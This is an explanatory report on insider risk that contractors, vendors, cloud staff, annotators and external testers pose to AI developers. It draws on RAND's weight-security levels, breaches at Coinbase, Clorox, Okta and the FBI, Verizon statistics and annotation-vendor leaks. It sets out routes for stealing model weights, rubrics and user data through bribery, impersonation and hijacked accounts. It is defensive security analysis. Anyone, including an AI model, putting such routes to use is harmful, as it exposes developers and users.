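# Contractors, vendors, cloud staff and external testers as insider risk at AI developers

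## Who has inside access without being an employee

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, depend on many people they do not employ. Some write and grade the examples a model learns from. Others run the rented computers it runs on, replace failed parts in data centres, or build products on the model at a partner company. Outside specialists and government staff test models, often before release. All of them need some access to things the developer keeps from the public. Anyone with such access can misuse it, sell it, have it stolen or expose something by mistake, which security specialists call insider risk.

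### Access, not employment

Standard definitions of an insider include people who are not employees. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies the word to anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's people, premises, information, equipment or networks. Its examples of people who carry a badge include a contractor, a vendor, a custodian and a repair person. Because the definition covers past access, a contractor whose job ended last month still counts. She remembers what she saw and may still have a working account.

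The CERT insider-threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which has studied insiders since 2001 and holds records of more than 3,000 incidents, draws the same boundary. An older CERT definition, which the security training body SANS quotes, names a current or former "employee, contractor, or other business partner". The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes an insider as an individual with authorised access to critical assets, and counts unintentional as well as malicious harm. It calls contractors, consultants, internet providers and cloud providers "trusted external entities", and advises organisations to treat all of them as potential insider threats when assessing risk.

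SANS regards the breadth of the official definitions as a problem, since most people who hear "insider threat" think of a trusted person doing harm on purpose. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the literature and found that most definitions of an insider are based on access and do not include malice. It also admitted that its own single definition had blurred the distinction between everyone with access and the few who become a threat. The sensible fix is to define "insider" without implying wrongdoing. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. A non-employee insider is one who works for another organisation or for themselves.

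Writers on AI security have adopted the wide definition. For instance, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts contractors with privileged access as insider threats, alongside employees. The case covered in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), however, involved an employee. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

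### What there is to take

An AI developer's most valuable asset is usually a set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, explains that weights condense all the computing power, data and technique that went into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of the network, but RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal it.

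A developer can close the account of someone who abuses its public service, but it cannot recall copied weights. They run on somebody else's machine, where the developer cannot watch what the model does, refuse a request or switch it off, and deleting one copy leaves every other copy intact. Legal demands help only a little. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes model size and use relevant to whether a takedown request works. Such requests are some help against a criminal selling access to a stolen model, but very little against a government that keeps one for itself.

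By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had "irreversibly leaked", and it cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak by someone who held a copy legitimately doesn't count as theft. Meta had been giving LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer. These accounts suggest that the leaks came from people who had been given access but didn't work for the developers.

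Besides weights, insiders may also know secret techniques and design details that make models better or cheaper. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines these secrets, some of which fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. A person can leave with them in memory, and a contract can't remove that knowledge.

### Six groups

Annotators write, rank or grade the examples that developers use to train and test models. Many work for a staffing or services vendor, or for one of its subcontractors. Cloud administrators are a cloud provider's employees or contractors who have privileged control over the machines it rents out. Data-centre technicians install, repair and remove equipment. Partners' engineers work for companies that host a developer's models or build on them under a commercial agreement. External evaluators are organisations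 that test models for dangerous capabilities, safety or security. Government testers do similar work for the state.

The table lists what each group can typically access. The entries are inferences from the work each group does, and an individual contract may allow much more or much less.

| Group | Weights | Unreleased model behaviour | Training data and methods | Code | User data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
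| Annotators | No | Often, when they grade a pre-release model | The examples and instructions they work on | Rarely | Sometimes, in conversations they review | No |
| Cloud administrators | Possibly, if the weights sit on machines they control | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | By remote control |
| Technicians | Only through disks or other components | No | Only through disks | Only through disks | Only through disks | Yes, by hand |
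| Partners' engineers | Sometimes, by contract | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, for their own customers | Sometimes, if the partner owns it |
| External evaluators | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, in documents | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Government testers | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, in documents | Rarely | Rarely | No |

Access to a model's weights and knowledge of its capabilities tend to belong to different outsiders. Cloud administrators and technicians may be able to reach the weights but have little need to know what the model can do. Annotators and testers learn a lot about an unreleased model's capabilities, mostly without ever having access to the weights. An attacker who wants to run a model would therefore approach the first group, while one who wants to know what a rival will release next would approach the second. Partners' engineers can be an exception, since some agreements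 give them both the weights and knowledge of what the model can do.

Wider access for testers also creates a risk that the table does not show. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that third parties may learn about a company's security architecture, which is sensitive even if they never see the model weights. The paper still describes the risk as manageable with technical, legal and physical safeguards.

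### One organisation hires, another grants access

When a developer employs someone directly, it checks the applicant, sets the pay, hears from a manager when the work goes badly, and can review the person's logins. When the insider is not an employee, this information is split between the developer and the vendor. The vendor knows who the worker is and whether there has been a pay dispute, while the developer knows which files the worker opened. Having a contract does not by itself mean that the two companies share this information, and a subcontractor adds another employer with whom the developer has no contract.

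This is a handicap because insider-risk work depends on combining different kinds of information. Gardner and colleagues find that technical, behavioural and organisational factors combine to produce insider threats. A large download at midnight may be harmless, but it is more concerning if the person was told that afternoon that their contract would end. In a split arrangement, perhaps nobody sees both facts.

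In one case that Gardner and colleagues describe, a US government agency took on a contractor as a systems administrator. He was often late or absent, and when his supervisor repeatedly warned him, he replied with threats. He then planted code that would delete all the agency's files once the volume of data reached a certain point. Staff found it only because he kept ringing them after his dismissal to ask whether the servers were working. He had not disclosed on his application that an earlier employer had fired him for misusing its computers. Gardner and colleagues think he might never have got the job if the contracting company had run background checks on its own employees.

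How far a developer can close the gap depends on the outside party. Gardner and colleagues rank outside suppliers by how much they will show a customer and how willing they are to accommodate its demands. Contractors hired for a specific job rank highest, followed by cloud providers and then utilities. An AI developer can probably dictate terms to a small annotation vendor. It has less bargaining power with the cloud company that supplies its computers, and it can hardly insist on interviewing a government's testers.

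Developers are tightening control over their own staff. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Employee vetting may still be inadequate, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient against foreign recruitment and applicants with stolen identities. A vendor may check its staff even less thoroughly, and the developer may not know what checks it ran.

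A vendor or evaluator often serves several developers, so one weak point can expose them all. Ofonagoro (2026) reports such a case in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. *Expanding External Access* warns that evaluators who review several companies could also carry tacit knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

### Four routes to harm

Deliberate theft or sabotage needs no outside attacker, because the insider already has the motive and the access. A thief still has to get the material out, and how hard that is depends heavily on the material. *AI Security Priorities* says that a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes, which is believable for documents and code. Weights can run to terabytes, though, and RAND argues that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. An outside sponsor can also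 plant someone who means harm from the first day, which requires a convincing candidate and an employer that does not vet applicants closely.

An attacker can use **bribery or coercion** to recruit an insider who had no plan to do harm. CISA calls these threats "collusive" and says they frequently involve cybercriminals who recruit insiders for fraud, espionage or theft of intellectual property. The attacker has to find a person with the right access, make contact without raising an alarm, and offer enough money or hold enough leverage. According to Constantin, Anthropic's stock-market filing warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The same pressure would work on a vendor's staff, whom Anthropic does not manage.

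**Stolen or shared credentials** let an attacker use an insider's access without the insider's consent, and often without their knowledge. A password, a software key or a logged-in session is enough. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials and social engineering (tricking people into giving access away) as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Sharing a login with a colleague helps an attacker, because it lets in someone no one approved and puts the wrong name in the logs. CISA's scheme has no separate category for stolen credentials and counts clicking a phishing link as an accident. A separate category is better, because a loyal worker can lose a password and no background check will predict it.

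**Error** requires the least effort from an attacker, who only has to be looking when the mistake happens. CISA distinguishes negligence from accidents. Negligent people know the rules and ignore them, for example by holding a secure door open for a stranger, while accidents include sending a sensitive file to a mistyped address. Training and discipline can reduce negligence. CISA accepts that accidents will happen whatever an organisation does, so it is more useful to ask how much any one mistake can expose.

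Actual attacks can combine an insider's actions with an outsider's use of their access. A bribed worker may hand over a password instead of a file, and a careless one may leave a password where a stranger can find it. Investigators still need to know whether the worker was bribed, careless or deceived, because dismissing a deceived worker, unlike a bribed one, does not remove a source of risk.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

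Much of the vocabulary for these threats at AI companies comes from RAND's 2024 report. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which category of attack a system should be able to stop.

| Attacker | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
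|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4: leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 |
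| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND uses more cautious wording for the higher security levels. It says a system at SL3 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

RAND places insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, though the measures overlap only partly. The category fits a disgruntled contractor acting alone much better than a cloud administrator working for a foreign intelligence service, who combines inside access with the money and patience of an OC4 or OC5 operation. A company that has reached SL3 against insiders has not covered the second case. This matters because *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to securing weights against cybercrime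 syndicates and insider threats, which is RAND's description of SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and non-employee insiders appear in more than one category. The list puts "vendors with access to information" under supply-chain attacks and "organizationally approved access" under human intelligence, alongside bribes and extortion. The feasibility ratings are based on expert judgement, supported by examples of real attacks, mostly from outside AI. The 32 experts RAND interviewed, two of them specialists in insider threats, generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

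RAND has not replaced the 2024 report. Its only revision, in June 2024, corrected formatting and made small additions. The July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the same five attackers, extends the framework from weights to know-how, and lists 44 attack methods instead of 38. The additions include risks from former employees and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for AI data centres.

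## Breaches through outsourced staff in the technology industry

Many of the best-documented breaches through outsourced workers happened outside AI, at organisations that pay another firm to answer customers' questions, reset employees' passwords or maintain software. These jobs are low-level but come with considerable access. Support agents have to open customers' accounts, and help desks have to be able to let locked-out employees back in. Attackers have gained this access by bribing workers, lying to them on the phone, and taking over their computers or accounts. In one case from 2026, a contractor gave attackers an opening just by leaving a task undone.

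### Bribery: Coinbase's support agents

In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. The agents needed to see account details for their work, but this access did not let them take customers' money. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals got no passwords, funds or private keys (the secret codes that control cryptocurrency). They wanted the records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports that the breach affected almost 70,000 customers.

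Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that runs customer support from countries where labour is cheaper. According to a September report in Fortune (2025), a class-action complaint alleges that a TaskUs employee in Indore, India, began stealing Social Security numbers, bank details and other data in September 2024 and agreed to sell it to the hackers. The alleged thefts began three months before the date Coinbase gives for the breach. TaskUs denies the accusations against it, and Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the criminals also targeted other outsourcing firms. If so, dropping one vendor would not have ended the risk, because the attackers could still look for willing agents at other vendors.

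Coinbase and its customers' lawyers disagree about when the company learned of the data theft. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, says the company's own monitoring detected that a small number of people at overseas support sites had improperly accessed customer information. Coinbase told regulators that it received an email demanding money on 11 May and then concluded that the earlier incidents were part of one campaign. The lawyers allege that Coinbase and a third party discovered the theft in January but did not disclose it until May, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy*.

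Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as discovering a breach. Monitoring can flag an agent who opens too many accounts, and a manager can dismiss that agent, without anyone realising that a criminal group is paying several agents. This is even harder to notice when the agents work for different vendors.

Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. It estimated that repairs and repayments to customers would cost between $180 million and $400 million (Fortune, May 2025). Although the stolen information was only what an agent could read on a screen, the estimate comes to roughly $2,600 to $5,700 for each affected customer.

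Better login security would have done little here, since a bribed agent signs in with their own account to a system they are supposed to use. Hiring checks may not help much either, because an applicant who is honest when hired may accept a bribe a year later. Such checks are more useful against, for example, North Korean operatives who take remote jobs under false names.

Some outsourced specialists turn to crime without being bribed. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a blog post by jcmunera (2026), mentions two American professionals who were each sentenced to four years in prison in April 2026 for ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. One had managed responses to hacks at a security firm, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. They attacked US companies, which may not have been their employers' clients.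 The case is still a warning about the outsiders a company lets in during an emergency, when it has the least time to check them.

### Impersonation: Clorox and Marks & Spencer

Calling a help desk and pretending to be an employee is a form of pretexting. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual analysis of security incidents, distinguishes pretexting from phishing, in which the attacker sends a message and waits for someone to act on it. A pretexter talks to the target live and can change the story when the target hesitates. Verizon points out that the usual training, which teaches people to spot suspicious emails, does not prepare them for this. Suspicion is especially hard to teach at a help desk, because the staff are there to be helpful.

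Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products, contracted the IT company Cognizant from 2013 to run its service desk, which employees contacted when they forgot a password or needed to reset a device. In August 2023 Clorox shut down some of its systems in response to a cyberattack, and product shortages followed. It later sued Cognizant, claiming that the attacker had gained access simply by asking the service desk for it.

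The complaint describes two calls in which the attacker impersonated the same employee. On the second, Business Today (2025) reports, the caller mentioned trouble with the VPN, the software that connects remote workers to the company network, and the agent reset the employee's main login password without challenging the caller. The filing includes what appears to be a transcript. As Cyber Daily describes it, the caller says they can't connect because they have no password, and the agent supplies one. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Clorox's lawyers as writing that "Cognizant is on tape handing over the keys" to the network.

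Clorox puts its total damage at $380 million, of which about $49 million went on repairs and most of the rest was lost business. The Record notes that the company has recovered $100 million from insurers. Commentators linked the attack to Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for this technique, but SecurityWeek cautions that nobody has confirmed the link.

Cognizant denies responsibility. In a statement to Benzinga, it called Clorox's internal security "inept" and said that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed. Both companies may be partly right, because the attacker needed both a skipped identity check and a network in which one reset password could lead to a shutdown of the business. A court may divide the damages according to the liability clauses in the contract.

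The British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks in 2025 after a similar deception. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had used a sophisticated impersonation to get in on 17 April, and that their route involved a third party. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings.

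Suspicion fell on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Indian IT company that ran Marks & Spencer's help desk. TCS told its shareholders in June 2025 that the attackers had compromised none of its systems or users. That could be true even if a help-desk worker had reset a Marks & Spencer password for an impostor, because the attacker would then have broken into the retailer's systems and might never have touched TCS's. It is unclear from the public statements whether this happened. Marks & Spencer moved the help-desk contract to another supplier that summer, but both companies said the process had begun in January, before the attack.

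### Hijacked machines and accounts: Okta and Discord

An attacker who takes over a vendor's computer can use its access without persuading anyone to help. In January 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ gained control of a machine used by a support engineer at Sykes, a subsidiary of the outsourcing company Sitel. The engineer handled support for Okta, whose software manages employees' logins at thousands of companies. Support engineers could view information about Okta's customers and help those customers' users reset passwords, but could not see the passwords.

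On 20 January, Okta noticed that someone had tried to add a new login method to the engineer's account from an unfamiliar location. It suspended the account and told Sitel, which hired a forensic firm. Okta received a summary of that firm's findings on 17 March. Okta's customers learned of the break-in five days later, when Lapsus$ published screenshots.

Okta first said the incident might have affected up to 366 customers. Its final investigation, published in April, found that the attacker controlled the machine for 25 minutes, looked at two customers' accounts, and failed to change any settings or reset any passwords. Sitel said the incident involved only the older Sykes network. The direct damage was small, but Okta needed three months to establish that, partly because the evidence was on another company's computers. Okta admitted that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information,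 and ended the relationship.

Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, disclosed in October 2025 that an attacker had reached customer-support records through an outside provider and was demanding a ransom. About 70,000 users may have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. They had submitted the photographs to appeal decisions about their age, so support staff had to be able to view them. Discord refused to pay and cut off the provider's access to its support system.

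Accounts differ on how the attacker got in. People claiming to be the hackers said they had used the account of an outsourced support agent. Discord named the provider as 5CA, a Dutch company. 5CA replied that nobody had hacked its systems and that it had not handled identity documents for Discord, but added that human error might have played a part. The hackers' claim and 5CA's denial could both be true if the agent's login belonged to a support system that 5CA did not run. Whoever ran the system, one support login may have been enough to reach users' passports.

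### Plain error: the FBI's unpatched system

The FBI removed a contractor on 5 October 2026 after hackers stole sensitive personal information about thousands of FBI employees. Brett Leatherman, the bureau's cyber chief, said in a statement that the contractor was responsible for keeping a system up to date and had failed to install a security patch. He did not accuse the contractor of helping the hackers.

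Leatherman did not name the system or the company that managed it. *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026) cites two sources who identified the company as the consulting firm Accenture and the system as PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for managing staff records. A hacking group called ShinyHunters said it had used a flaw in PeopleSoft to break into the FBI's job site in September. Accenture said it was proud to support the FBI's mission and did not answer questions about the contractor.

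*FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau blamed the contractor for not applying an available fix for a weakness in PeopleSoft. Oracle had issued a warning and fixes in June, on the same day that Google warned of a ShinyHunters-linked campaign against PeopleSoft users. In the breach, hackers took descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence work, the street addresses of people who run human sources, and medical and psychiatric records.

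Removing the contractor is a weak remedy for this kind of failure, though it may be fair. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as ones attackers are already exploiting, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. An organisation that depends on one person to install an urgent patch needs someone else to check that the patch is in place, whichever company employs them.

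### How often third parties are involved

Cases like these do not show how common the problem is. The most quoted figure comes from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from the year to October 2025. Of these, 48% involved a third party, up from 30% in the previous edition. In the report, a breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data.

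Verizon counts a third party as involved in any of three situations. The table matches these situations to the cases above, but the matches are inferences from Verizon's definitions.

| What Verizon counts | Closest case | Part played by outsourced staff |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw or a planted back door in a vendor's software | FBI | None needed, though here a contractor missed the patch |
| An attack on a vendor's systems, or on the customer's account there, that reaches data the vendor stores | Discord | Possibly a hijacked agent's account |
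| An attack on a vendor that has a connection or credentials to the customer's own systems | Clorox, Okta | A deceived agent; a hijacked engineer's machine |

The 48% is a poor guide to the danger from people because it includes the software row. The FBI breach would count as third-party even if the bureau's own employee had missed the patch, because the flaw was in Oracle's product. Verizon introduced this broad definition two years earlier, and its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) called the inclusion of exploited flaws "the controversial part" and acknowledged that they drove the total. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, defended the choice in Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) on the grounds that a company's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable. That is reasonable advice for someone buying software, but the definition is less useful to someone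 worried about insiders because it mixes software flaws with the danger from people.

Of the breaches in the 2026 edition that did not begin with an error or insider misuse, 31% began with an exploited software flaw. If nearly all of those flaws were in vendors' products, perhaps a fifth of all breaches involved a third party in some other way. This estimate is rough because many breaches combine several causes, and even that fifth would include attacks on vendors' servers in which no worker did anything wrong.

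Other figures in the same data come closer to measuring human conduct:

- Business partners were rarely the party responsible for a breach. Verizon counts a partner as responsible only if it initiated the incident, so a vendor that attackers merely passed through does not qualify.
- Misuse of legitimate access made up 3% of breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), down from 7% a year earlier. This is the category that best fits a bribed agent, but it also includes ordinary employees.
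- Pretexting was the way in for 6% of breaches. Verizon does not limit this to outsourced help desks, so their share must be smaller.

None of these numbers is for outsourced staff alone. Verizon groups independent contractors with employees as "internal" but treats an outsourced IT company as a partner, so two people doing the same job could be counted differently depending on who hired them. Bribery and deception of outsourced workers probably cause a small share of known breaches, some of which are extremely expensive.

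The third-party share was 9% in the data behind the 2023 edition, then rose to 15%, 30% and 48% in the next three. Companies probably do depend more on vendors than they did, and attackers have learned that one vendor can lead to many victims. But part of the latest rise may come from changes in what Verizon collected. Verizon says it has expanded its set of contributors and now collects data in bulk from large public extortion campaigns, which often work through a single vendor or piece of software.

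### How far the cases apply to AI developers

The cases apply almost directly to the user data that AI developers hold. This data includes account details and private conversations, and some developers let outside workers see part of it. A support agent who can open a user's conversations to investigate a complaint is in much the same position as Coinbase's agents. Buyers of this data would probably be the same kind of criminals, who would use it for impersonation and extortion.

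Help-desk fraud is also a risk for AI developers, but what an attacker could take depends on whose password they get. A researcher's account may give access to internal documents, code and discussions of unreleased models. Model weights should be harder to steal this way, because the attacker would need both an account that can read them and a way to get such large files out unnoticed. They would be easier to steal if many employees had that access, or if the help desk could reset an administrator's login as easily as anyone else's.

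The theft of model weights would also cause a different kind of loss. Clorox could restart its systems and claim on its insurance, and Coinbase could repay customers. Similar steps would not undo the theft of an AI developer's weights, because the thief would still have a working copy. The dollar figures in these cases therefore give little idea of the losses from such a theft.

The public record probably underrepresents espionage relative to extortion. Coinbase, Okta and Discord all faced attackers who wanted attention or money and revealed themselves by sending a demand or posting screenshots. Coinbase and Okta had noticed something suspicious earlier but had not grasped its extent. A government that paid a vendor's employee for a copy of an AI model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and Verizon notes that insiders who take proprietary data for a competitor or for themselves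 are often among the hardest to catch. The absence of known thefts by outsourced staff at AI developers is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

Verizon's percentages vary too much by industry to fill this gap. Third parties were involved in 61% of breaches in manufacturing but only 32% in healthcare, and any figure for an AI developer would be a guess. The cases also cover a narrow range of jobs, mostly customer support, help desks and routine maintenance. None involves a cloud administrator with control over a customer's machines, a technician who handles disks, or an evaluator testing an unreleased model.

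## Data annotators and the companies that employ them

Annotators are probably the largest group of outsiders who work on AI models. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and writers to produce training data, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. Few annotators have any access to a model's weights, but they do learn what a developer wants its next model to do better and how the developer will judge whether it has improved.

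### From request to finished data

An annotation job starts when a developer finds something its model does badly and asks a vendor for examples that will help it improve. The request alone can reveal the developer's plans. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the Chinese company Tencent prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A competitor who read that request would know where Tencent hoped to make progress.

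Some developers send vendors more than a list of topics. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, by the industry writer seanzcai, describes labs that have their own "environments", practice software in which a model attempts a task and gets a score. These labs ask the vendor only for worked examples of reasoning that fit their specification. The vendor has less work, but anyone there who handles the environment may see how the developer scores its model.

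The vendor then turns the request into a project with a codename, written instructions and a chat channel. The codename hides the client's identity from casual observers, but annotators still learn the purpose of the work because they need to know what a good answer looks like. Managers at the vendor also know the client's name, the price, the deadline and how much data the client wants.

The vendor may subcontract the work. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese data trade, describes orders worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that pass through several layers of subcontractors, with the people at the bottom earning 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 US cents) an item. Each layer needs at least some of the instructions to do the work.

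A 2026 feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives the clearest account of what the freelancer sees. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them") follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to ChatGPT. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor and an interview by an AI called Melvin. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

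Mercor added Katya to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already at work. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. A single task took hours. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her which company's AI she was training or what the project was for. But she saw the instructions and her own tasks, and could presumably read whatever her colleagues posted in the channel.

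Other annotators compare or grade a model's answers. If the model is not yet public, they learn what it can do before the developer's customers and competitors do. Each person sees only a small part of its behaviour, but a few hundred graders who shared what they had seen could work out its capabilities fairly well.

Other workers review finished tasks before they go to the client. Reviewers see the work of many annotators, and the vendor's system holds all the work. Z Finance reports that some Chinese buyers test each vendor's data by training a model with and without it, and blacklist vendors whose data does not help. Unless prevented, the vendor can keep a copy after delivery. Z Finance also reports accusations that vendors stole data or siphoned it off as it passed through their software interfaces.

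### Why a rubric can be worth more than a dataset

The list of criteria that Katya wrote is called a rubric. Developers have come to depend on rubrics because much professional work, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement, has no automatic test like checking whether a program runs. Earlier chatbots learned largely from people's choices between two answers, which *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, calls "a crude signal".

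A rubric breaks a judgement into parts that a person or another model can mark separately. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if an answer meets it and 0 if not, the score is the sum of *wᵢcᵢ* over all criteria. Suppose the task is to write a memo on a company merger. The rubric might give 3 points for naming the right regulator, 4 for calculating the market share correctly, and −5 for inventing a source. A memo that does all three scores 2 out of a possible 7.

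During reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to the same task, a grader scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The same rubric can score any number of new answers, including ones better than the annotator could have written, whereas an ideal answer gives the model only one example to imitate.

A rubric also reveals a developer's standards. Someone who reads a thousand of them can work out, for example, how much the developer values caution over helpfulness or which mistakes it is trying to remove. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) makes a similar point about training methods in general, which it describes as harder for a competitor to replicate than a dataset. A competitor could also rewrite stolen rubrics in its own words, and the theft would be very hard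 to prove from the finished model.

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises a Mercor guide in which the company used 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a separate set of 480 problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16% to 27%. That is a large gain for so few tasks, though Mercor sells such tasks and has an interest in the result. The experiment also did not compare rubrics with ideal answers.

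Rubrics alone are of limited use to a thief. Training on them takes computing power, a reliable grader and a model that already succeeds some of the time, since a model that always scores zero produces no successes to reinforce. Training on ideal answers may improve a weak model more. Many rubrics also apply only to the task they were written for, so a thief needs the tasks as well.

### What annotators disclose, and whose chats they read

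Annotators and vendors' staff sometimes tell outsiders about their work. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) drew on internal conversations its reporters viewed and on messages to contractors. It disclosed the name of a Meta project, Chordus, and its purpose of teaching models to check their answers against several internet sources. Somebody with access must have passed this on. The harm to Meta was probably slight, and the disclosure was useful to contractors whose work had stopped without a full explanation.

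Katya's account gives more detail about daily work but less about the client, because she did not know who the client was. Keeping clients' names from annotators therefore gives some protection. It protects less against a competitor who pays a dozen people from the same channel, because they could pool their instructions and perhaps recognise the model from its style. Monitoring software may not catch them either, because it cannot detect a phone pointed at the screen.

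Competitors can also hire the people who run the projects. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that Mercor tried to recruit employees of a rival vendor, micro1, by offering them between $500,000 and $2 million to sign. Nothing in the article suggests that Mercor asked for secrets, but project managers who change jobs have a good idea of what their former clients wanted.

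Some annotation work creates risks for the public as well as the developer. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another, rating conversations between a chatbot and real users. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. She had to read their messages to judge whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The offer came on a Sunday evening, and training was due to start 45 minutes after she signed.

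People practising a language tend to talk about their families, jobs and health. These details stay in the text even after the account name is deleted. A rater could copy the conversations and sell them, as Coinbase's support agents did with customer records. Developers can reduce this risk by removing personal details before raters see the text and by showing each rater only short extracts, although an extract may be too short to judge the tone of a long conversation.

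### Scale AI's public documents

In June 2025 the news site Business Insider found that Scale AI, then one of the largest annotation vendors, had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarises what they contained:

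- At least seven Google manuals marked confidential described particular weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to address them.
- Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech, with standards for how expressive it should sound.
- xAI's files described at least ten projects. One of them, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of subjects.

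Strangers could also edit some of the files. Someone who changed an instruction might have led hundreds of annotators to reward the wrong behaviour, and the developer would have paid for data that made its model worse. Ticong mentions no sign that anyone did this. Reviewers might have noticed a crude change, but a small one in a long manual would be easier to miss.

This was a systematic error, and no one had to break in, bribe anyone or steal a password to read the files. Contractors told Business Insider that the arrangement was "incredibly janky". Link sharing is convenient when a vendor adds hundreds of freelancers in a week, but the vendor doesn't choose who reads the file, and a contractor who has left can keep using the link. Scale had also not always removed its clients' names, and some of the Google files still carried Google's branding.

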